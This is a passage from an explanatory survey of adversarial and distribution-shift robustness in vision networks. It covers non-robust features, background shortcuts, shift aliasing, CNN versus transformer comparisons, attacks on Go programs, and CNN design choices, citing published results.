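Comparisons between people and networks are safer because all were tested on the same pictures. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. The modern network's training included pasting pieces of one image into another, which may have made it better at handling pictures with tile-like borders, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that it uses shape as people do. Newer networks don't always do better, since an EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

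Cue-conflict tests show which feature a CNN follows when two disagree, which rarely happens in real photographs, while suppression tests show how much its accuracy depends on a feature when it can fall back on others. A CNN could therefore label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise most cats whose fur has been smoothed. Both experiments suggest that standard CNNs depend more on small-scale structure than people do, and part of the dispute is over whether to call that structure texture or local shape.

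Neither design shows that this dependence causes failures under corruption, and Burgert and colleagues didn't test robustness. They found that the features CNNs rely on depend on the task. CNNs for satellite images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour. Forcing such networks to use shape could remove information they need.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

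The linear account of adversarial perturbations did not explain why training makes networks sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns predict the class. Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint checkerboard that raised or lowered each pixel value by one brightness step, and every dog photograph contained the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs by the checkerboard alone. An attacker could then make that network classify any cat as a dog by changing each value by only two steps.

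For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after the worst allowed change, so that for some γ > 0,

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If f is +1 for the cats' checkerboard and −1 for the dogs', the first average is 1 and the second is −1.

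Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its second-to-last layer. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with 48.2% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images and 82.5% for adversarial training. When they built the dataset with an ordinarily trained network instead, robust accuracy was 0.8%.

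The second experiment did the reverse and kept only the non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
4. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

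To a person, the new training set looks like dogs, ships and frogs with random labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, far above the 10% expected by chance. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible objects would do badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. Networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns, which helps explain why perturbations transfer between them.

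### Do these patterns explain every adversarial perturbation?

Not all adversarial perturbations work by changing useful patterns in an image. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. If perturbations worked only by changing useful patterns, a new network should have been able to learn from these too, but it couldn't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test. Training on these perturbations gave 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed wrong labels, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations.

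Some adversarial perturbations exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. To see how common these are, they trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different random starting weights, then checked whether perturbations made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful perturbations had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, only 0.2% had little effect. Bugs therefore matter mainly at very small budgets, and nearly all successful perturbations at 8/255 affect patterns that the copies share.

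Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features worked well in ordinary training with labels but poorly in several kinds of training without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They therefore regard these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, because ordinary training with labels produced most of the vulnerable classifiers.

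The first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the closest to a causal test, because changing the features in the training images also changed robustness. But the benefit disappears at larger budgets. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, ordinary training on the filtered images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at an l∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again exploited non-robust features, so the filtering evidently hadn't removed them. The filtering may also have passed on other properties of the adversarially trained network used to make the images. The experiment supports a causal role for non-robust features but doesn't show how much of the vulnerability they account for.

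Robustness can also improve while the useful patterns stay just as fragile. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The method raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, mostly by reducing bugs. The average l∞ change needed to alter the useful patterns stayed at 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

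### A test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets of small medical images, using WideResNets and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on non-robust features did better than chance on all five. On tissue images, their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing.

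The researchers also used adversarial training to discourage networks from using these features. Balanced accuracy, in per cent:

| | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

On four of the five datasets, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images but much more accurate on corrupted ones. The exception was chest X-rays for pneumonia. Mouton and colleagues attribute the large drops under corruption to non-robust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training can also change a network in other ways. They also didn't compare adversarial training with training on varied or corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels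 and the corruptions were artificial, so the result may not hold for scans from another hospital.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the network will be used. The pneumonia networks had learned one when they relied partly on which hospital an X-ray came from. Shortcuts aren't always fragile to adversarial perturbations. Green grass behind a cow is plainly visible and survives small perturbations, but it doesn't help a network recognize a cow on a beach.

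In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random one. Both sets have the same kind of cut-and-paste artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. Networks were less accurate with random backgrounds, and they could often guess the class from the background alone. When each object was placed on the background that was most harmful for it, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects they had classified correctly without a background.

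Training on images with random backgrounds made networks rely less on the background and classify more accurately when it changed. The causal link is clearer here than for texture because the training removed the same cue that the test made misleading. For the same reason, the benefit may be limited to changes of background. Noise and adversarial perturbations usually leave the background recognisable, so a network that ignores it can still fail on them.

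## Is convolution itself to blame, and are transformers more robust?

Convolution is probably not the main cause of these failures. CNNs and vision transformers of similar size resist adversarial attacks about equally well when both are trained with suitable methods, and redesigned CNNs can match transformers on corrupted and unusual images. But CNNs do have one weakness that follows from their design. They shrink their feature maps by discarding values, so shifting an image by one pixel can change the predicted label.

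### How a one-pixel shift changes the label

If every layer of a CNN were translation equivariant, averaging each channel of the last layer over all positions would give the same numbers wherever the object was, apart from effects at the image's edges. Pooling and strides larger than 1 prevent this.

Max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the original row one step to the right, with the last value re-entering on the left, gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern is the same, but its average after pooling has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

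Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains this example by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, moving one position at a time, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the input only shifts this row. The second step keeps every other value, so which values remain depends on the pattern's position.

Strided layers in a CNN can cause aliasing, the distortion that arises when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its fine detail. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the signal's highest frequency, and most CNNs do nothing to ensure this. Leaving edge effects aside, a strided network's output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of the network's total stride in both directions. ResNet-50 shrinks an image from 224 pixels across to 7, a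 total stride of 32, so the guarantee covers one in 1,024 possible shifts.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured this effect on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they moved the network's input crop by one pixel diagonally, the top prediction changed for 5 to 14% of the images, depending on the network and the software package that supplied its weights. When they shrank each image to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction up to about 30% of the time. Unlike an attacker, they didn't search for a shift that would change the prediction.

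Training normally uses random crops, so networks see shifted copies of their training images. Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches them to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the face. Shifting a test image hardly ever changed the prediction when the image was very similar to the training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar images, even with ordinary crops.

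Newer networks are steadier, but not immune. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window over a slightly larger picture, much as a small turn of the camera would, so that one column of pixels left the image and a new one entered on the other side. The share of images whose label changed, in per cent:

| Network | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst shift, size 9 |
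|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt, small version | 3.9 | 10.2 | 24.8 |
| ConvNeXt, large version | 2.1 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion web images | 5.6 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| Alias-free CNN | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 |

OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50 despite its enormous training set, while the large ConvNeXt changed its labels only about half as often as the small one. A shift can also change a network's internal representation of an image without changing the label. Shifman and Weiss used each network's representation of an image to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. With DINOv2, at least one one-pixel shift changed which picture was found for 38% of the images. This matters for systems that use such representations to search or compare images.

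### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding any of it. Zhang inserted a small blur between the two steps of max pooling. In the example, the blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Keeping every other value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two outputs are much closer than before, and both average 0.75. The same blur works for strided convolutions.

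With blur filters of increasing width, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although Zhang had expected that blurring might hurt it by removing information.

The blur also helped with corruptions. The widest filter lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.4 to 73.4. Its plain average error there fell by 2.5 points, more than the gain on clean images, so corruption reduced the blurred network's accuracy by less. The blur helped more with high-frequency corruptions such as noise and pixelation. On short clips in which a picture gradually changes, the share of consecutive frames given different labels fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. These gains are useful for a change that adds no learned weights, but they are small compared with the 25 points that training on Gaussian noise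 added to a ResNet-50's accuracy on that noise.

Blurring before sampling is an incomplete remedy because a ReLU can create new fine detail after the blur. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single spike. Blurring and sampling turn it into 0, 4, 4, 0 at one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 at the next. Both rows add up to 8, so a network that only averaged them would produce the same output for each. But if the next layer responds only to values above 5, it responds to the 6 in the second row and to nothing in the first. In their tests on shrunken images, a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of networks with blurring about 15% of the time.

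Zhang left adversarial attacks to future work, and the evidence on them is mostly indirect. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, cite measurements showing that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary ones. This is a correlation, and adversarial training may reduce aliasing as a side effect. The correlation still led researchers to propose alias-free downsampling to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur in forms of adversarial training that use less compute.

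### Exact invariance, but only to wrap-around shifts

A network can also avoid the problem by choosing which values to keep. Shifting an image moves its values from one sampling grid to another without changing them. With stride 2 in both directions, there are four possible grids. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the grid whose values have the greatest l2 norm.

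The one-dimensional example has two grids, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The network keeps the second because it has the greater norm, whether or not the input has moved. Later ReLUs can't undo this because they receive identical values either way.

On ImageNet, the method was tested with random circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other, and the network's filters wrapped around in the same way. It raised a ResNet-18's consistency under these shifts from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Consistency was 100% even before training. With ordinary padding and cropped shifts on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's consistency rose only from 90.8% to 95.1%.

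Invariance to shifts doesn't make a network robust to every other change. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned CIFAR-10 test images upside down, their shift-invariant ResNet-18 still gave every shifted copy of an image the same label. But its accuracy was 44.8%, about the same as that of an ordinary network trained on shifted images.

Shifman and Weiss object to guarantees based on circular shifts because cameras don't wrap pictures around. The alias-free CNN in their table never changes its output under circular shifts, yet realistic one-pixel shifts still changed some of its labels. They propose changing how the image is cropped and leaving the network as it is. A fixed rule scores every possible crop, and only the highest-scoring one is passed to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. With DINOv2, this cut the share of images with a harmful one-pixel shift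 from 6.6% to 1.3% without retraining, but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Even a random scoring rule works, since the crop only has to be the same each time, not well centred.

### Can shift invariance make attacks easier?

Making a network ignore shifts may make it more vulnerable to other changes. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, show this with two images of d pixels, both grey (0) except for a white dot (1) in one and a black dot (−1) in the other. The images are 2 apart, so a linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, 1 away from each.

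Now suppose the classifier has to recognise the dot at any position. A linear score adds up weights times pixel values, so a white dot at position i scores exactly the weight wᵢ. Every wᵢ therefore has to be positive, and the smallest one determines how safe the classifier is. If the weights have a total length of 1, the best choice is to make them all equal:

wᵢ = 1/√d

The classifier then measures only average brightness, and each image lies 1/√d from the boundary instead of 1. For a 28 × 28 image, that distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. The margin, the gap between the two classes, shrinks from 2 to 2/√d.

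Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer CNN of a certain type, although nonlinear, also learns a flat boundary on this problem, with the same small margin. The CNNs they trained behaved similarly. An attack had to move an image by nearly 1 to fool a fully connected network, but only by about 1/√d to fool a shift-invariant CNN.

Their most direct test on real images used MNIST. They trained one-layer CNNs that differed only in their amount of wrap-around padding, which determines how far the filters can slide. The network with no padding, which is equivalent to a fully connected one, predicted the same label after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most padding. The networks that were more consistent under shifts were less robust to attacks.

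For large networks, the evidence is only correlational. Among the CNNs tested on ImageNet, AlexNet's predictions were the least consistent when images were shifted and the most robust to adversarial attack. Vision transformers were also less consistent and more robust than ResNets pre-trained on the same images. But AlexNet and a modern ResNet differ in depth, normalisation and many other ways that could also affect robustness. Singla and colleagues also used only PGD attacks, so gradient masking could have distorted some comparisons.

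Shift invariance doesn't always reduce robustness. In another experiment, Singla and colleagues built the classes from sine waves of different frequencies. With 50 waves per class, fooling the shift-invariant CNN took an average l2 change of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for a fully connected network. With random patterns instead of waves, the CNN was easier to fool, at 0.03 compared with 0.11. Shifting a sine wave produces only mixtures of the same sine and cosine, so the shifted copies add no new directions to the data. Shifted copies of a random pattern spread out in every direction, which can bring the classes closer together. Photographs are neither sine waves nor random patterns, so these results don't show how much shift invariance affects robustness on them.

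Zhang's results don't contradict this, since he measured robustness to corruptions and Singla and colleagues measured robustness to attacks. A designer who adds a blur to make a network steadier should test the network against attacks separately.

### The first comparisons with transformers

Singla and colleagues' finding that transformers did better under attack matched other results from around 2021. Shao and colleagues reported that transformers resisted attacks better than CNNs, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pre-training also did better on corrupted images and cue conflicts. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons were unfair. The comparisons often set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with 86 million, and the networks could also differ in training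 data, training time and augmentation.

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through the ImageNet training data, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy on clean images and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Both fell to zero at the usual budget of 4/255, so the transformer had an advantage only against much smaller changes.

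They then gave both networks adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S, which also uses GELU | 66.5 | 35.5 |

The transformer's 9-point lead disappeared once the CNN used the same activation function, so attention wasn't needed to close the gap. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the transformer's training recipe, although it is part of the network's design.

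Patch attacks, which can change pixels by any amount within a few small areas, gave a similar result. With patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. Adding CutMix raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and combining it with a second augmentation method gave 52.4%. The training recipe could therefore account for the whole difference.

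A comparison can be unfair even when both networks are trained with the same recipe, because a recipe tuned for one architecture can make the other look weak. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S adversarially with the CNN's optimiser and without strong augmentation, it lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under PGD. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

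The transformer did keep its lead on unusual images. Without extra training data, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on stylised images. Bai and colleagues attributed most of this lead to the transformer's attention-based architecture, because changing the training setup had only small effects.

### Architecture without attention

Bai and another member of that team soon found evidence against this explanation. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network with DeiT's own recipe for 300 passes through the training data, using roughly equal computation. ResNet-50 still did worse than DeiT-S. They then borrowed features of transformers other than attention, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers.

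| Network | Stylised images, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Redesigned ResNet | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

The redesigned CNN matched DeiT-S on corruptions and beat it on the other three tests. All three networks used the same training recipe, so Bai and colleagues were right that architecture mattered here, but wrong about which part of it mattered. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 76.7, so the modern recipe removed about 25 points and the redesign another 9.

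However, Wang and colleagues chose their design by trying many variants on these same benchmarks, while DeiT-S had no such tuning. Their result shows that a CNN can be as robust as this transformer, but not that CNNs are generally better. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) similarly found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and leading transformers. They also found that both families tended to rely on texture, backgrounds and other simple cues.

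These results don't show whether transformers are more robust than CNNs when networks and datasets are very large. The best transformer outperformed the strongest CNN in the LAION-C table, but the two also differed in size and pre-training, so the gap may not be due to architecture. A fair test would train a CNN and a transformer on the same billions of images with equally well-tuned recipes.

### Newer evidence on attention

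Attention doesn't protect a network against shifts either. Cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches is equivalent to a convolution with stride 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT-Small, a transformer that begins with a few strided convolutions. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% under the worst circular shift of up to six pixels in each direction. When they cropped the images instead of wrapping them around, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other network they tested, though it was about three times as large as the others.

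Filtering XCiT's signals at each step where fine detail could be lost or created removed most of the aliasing. XCiT's form of attention helps because it compares channels instead of positions, and those comparisons don't change when all the channels shift together. Accuracy under the worst shift rose to 81.3%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 81.8%. However, training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight graphics processors, which is a lot of extra computation for robustness to one kind of change.

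Recent theory suggests why attention may add little under adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial images. In each image, one patch contains a signal vector that indicates the class, and the others contain only noise. With a small perturbation budget, the attention layer learns to favour the patch with the signal. With a moderate budget, still no larger than about the length of the signal vector, the perturbations cancel out the updates that would teach it to do so. The layer then weights all patches almost equally, and the transformer becomes a linear model.

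That linear model can still be robust. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack is at most

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. The bound is tiny when patches are large and the signal is clear, and it weakens as τ approaches the signal's length. So adversarial training can work for transformers, as earlier theory had shown for simpler networks, but at moderate budgets attention contributes almost nothing to the result. Real transformers have many layers, and their useful information is rarely in a single patch, so this is a possible mechanism and not an established one. In practice transformers remain fragile, and Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, include brittleness under small perturbations among their known failures.

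### A test outside photographs

Convolutional networks can also be attacked in the board game Go, where photographs can't be the cause of the weakness. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, uses a convolutional network to evaluate positions and guide its search through possible moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well in general. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to prevent the capture.

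Convolution was a plausible cause of Go programs' trouble with rings of stones, because small filters need many layers to follow a ring around the board, whereas attention can connect distant points in one step. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* by building a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the CNN. A newly trained attacker still won 78% of its games against it, again by capturing rings. In the same study, new attackers won 91% and 81% of their games against two convolutional versions that had trained against earlier attacks.

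The attacker's 78% win rate against the transformer doesn't show that it was safer than the original KataGo, because the attackers were trained differently and the win rate also depends on how far ahead the defending program searches. But the transformer made the same blunder without any convolutional layers, so convolution can't explain its failure. Both programs learned from self-play games, in which such rings of stones rarely matter, so this gap in their experience is at least as likely a cause as the architecture.

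## Which design choices inside a CNN change its robustness?

The activation function, the first layers, and the balance between depth and width can each change a CNN's robust accuracy by a few percentage points. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined several such changes and raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 35.0% to 44.1% at a perturbation size of 4/255, with almost no extra parameters. But some choices that improve robustness to l∞ perturbations reduce robustness to l2 perturbations.

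Most of the evidence comes from networks that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images. Without this training, robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets is close to zero whatever the design, so there is little to compare.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, one change at a time

ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in about ten ways, so comparing the two finished networks can't show which differences matter. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, made the changes step by step. They trained each version for 16 passes through ImageNet against l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They then attacked it on 1,000 images, once with the same budget and once with an l2 budget of 2, which it had not trained against. Accuracy, in per cent:

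| Network | Clean | l∞ attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 62.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| with GELU instead of ReLU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with depth-wise convolutions | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| with a patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| with a patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |

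Depth-wise convolutions, ConvNeXt's single-channel filters, save weights, which Croce and Hein spent on 1.5 times as many channels.

An accuracy near 30% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of almost 3 points, so none of the single changes clearly affects l∞ robustness, but combinations do. The patch stem and GELU changed robust accuracy by −0.7 and +1.5 points separately, but by +5.3 together. The effects of design choices therefore don't add up, and a change that seems useless in one network may help in another.

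Croce and Hein also trained three of the designs for 100 epochs. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% accuracy under the l∞ attack. Adding the patch stem and depth-wise convolutions raised this to 44.0%, and the complete ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard version, reached 46.2%. Those two additions therefore accounted for 7.3 of the 9.5 percentage points gained.

Croce and Hein give no separate result for ConvNeXt's larger filters, so their experiment doesn't show how much filter size contributes to robustness.

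### The stem

The stem, the first part of a network, shrinks the image before the main blocks process it. ResNet-50 uses a strided convolution and max pooling, while ConvNeXt uses a patch stem, a single layer that handles each 4 × 4 square of pixels separately.

In Croce and Hein's experiment, the patch stem doubled accuracy under the l2 attack and left l∞ accuracy about the same. They suspect that it helps because each patch contains few numbers. For a perturbation δ with d values,

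‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d, which is about 388 for a whole image but only about 7 for a 4 × 4 colour patch, where d is 48. Training against one norm might therefore carry over better to the other for patches than for whole images.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found an even better stem for this purpose, one with overlapping filters. They replaced ConvNeXt-T's patch layer with two 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 2, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU, which left the parameter count at 28.6 million. With the same basic training, accuracy rose only from 37.1% to 37.6% under l∞ attacks, but from 28.9% to 40.2% under l2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Separate patches therefore can't be the whole reason for good l2 robustness, and Singh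 and colleagues call the cause an open question.

The benefit of a convolutional stem shrinks in larger networks. With an improved training recipe and 50 passes, the stem added 9.7 points of l2 accuracy to ConvNeXt-T, 7.0 to a version with 50 million parameters and 1.5 to one with 89 million.

In the same study, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from the 37.6% above to 50.2%, with little of the final figure due to the stem. Initialising with an ordinarily trained network added 4.6 points, heavy data augmentation 5.3, longer training 2.0 and a stronger attack during training 0.7.

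Peng and colleagues varied the stem of a ResNet-50, kept the rest of the network and its training the same, and measured accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The original stem gave 30.6%. A stem with 4 × 4 filters gave 31.7% at stride 4, where the patches don't overlap, then 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2% at strides of 3, 2 and 1. A smaller stride increases the overlap and also keeps more detail in the early layers, so either may explain the gain. Leaving out the max pooling and shrinking the feature maps later gave 33.1%. Raising the stem channels from 64 to 96 added 1.5 points with only about 10,000 extra parameters.

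ResNet-50's original stem is also convolutional, yet it did worse than the patch stem in Peng and colleagues' test and in Croce and Hein's l2 test. The benefit evidently comes from shrinking the image more gently, not from convolution itself.

### Activation functions

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. GELU (x · Φ(x)) and SiLU (x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)) have nearly the same shape, but their slopes change smoothly. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbations and to adjust the weights, so smoother gradients could plausibly improve both steps.

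GELU raised the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 under PGD by 2.5 points, and SiLU raised it by 3.5. Versions of SiLU with a learned shape had given mixed results on CIFAR-10, and they did no better than plain SiLU on ImageNet.

The gain from replacing ReLU with GELU depends heavily on the rest of the set-up. It was 9 points in Bai and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 with a transformer, 2.5 in Peng and colleagues' experiment and 1.5 in Croce and Hein's. The effect can change sign under l2 attacks, where GELU lowered the robustness of Croce and Hein's ResNet-50 by 3.1 points with its original stem but raised it by 2.2 with the patch stem.

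ConvNeXt has one activation function per block, while ResNet-50 has three. Liu and colleagues found that removing activations improved clean accuracy, but Peng and colleagues found that it reduced robustness. Accuracy under PGD attack, averaged over the possible activation positions, was 29.0% with two activations per block and 24.8% with one.

### Normalisation and Layer Scale

The later steps of Croce and Hein's conversion include the change from batch to layer normalisation. Each row keeps all the changes above it, and the first starts from the last network in the previous table:

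| Change | Clean | l∞ attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 62.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the maps | 64.1 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
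| Complete ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Layer Scale | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Batch normalisation may harm robustness in two ways. It divides each channel by a standard deviation saved from training, so if a channel varied little in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, every change in that channel is magnified tenfold, including changes made by an attacker. A perturbation can also shift a channel's average, so the saved statistics may fit perturbed images badly.

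Neither reason is decisive. Later weights can shrink the values that the division magnified, and layer normalisation also divides by a standard deviation. Adversarial training collects normalisation statistics at least partly from perturbed images.

There is little direct evidence on how normalisation affects robustness. Switching to layer normalisation raised accuracy by 2.5 points under the l∞ attack and 2.2 under the l2 attack, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. The 2.5-point gain amounts to 25 of 1,000 images. The switch also came after many other changes, so it might have a different effect in an ordinary ResNet. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent robustness, since the modified ResNet-50 that reached 44.0% still used it.

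Layer Scale multiplies each channel by a learned number just before the residual addition. Adding it gained 1.4 points under the l∞ attack but lost 7.2 under the l2 attack. Removing activation and normalisation layers did the reverse, losing 1.8 points under l∞ and gaining 8.1 under l2. Anyone who tuned a design on l∞ attacks alone would therefore keep Layer Scale and miss the loss under l2.

### Depth, width and parameter count

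For a fixed number of parameters, a designer can build a deep, narrow network or a shallow, wide one. Peng and colleagues describe this balance with a ratio. If stage i has Dᵢ residual blocks, whose 3 × 3 convolutions have Wᵢ channels, and there are n stages, then

width-depth ratio = (W₁/D₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁/Dₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

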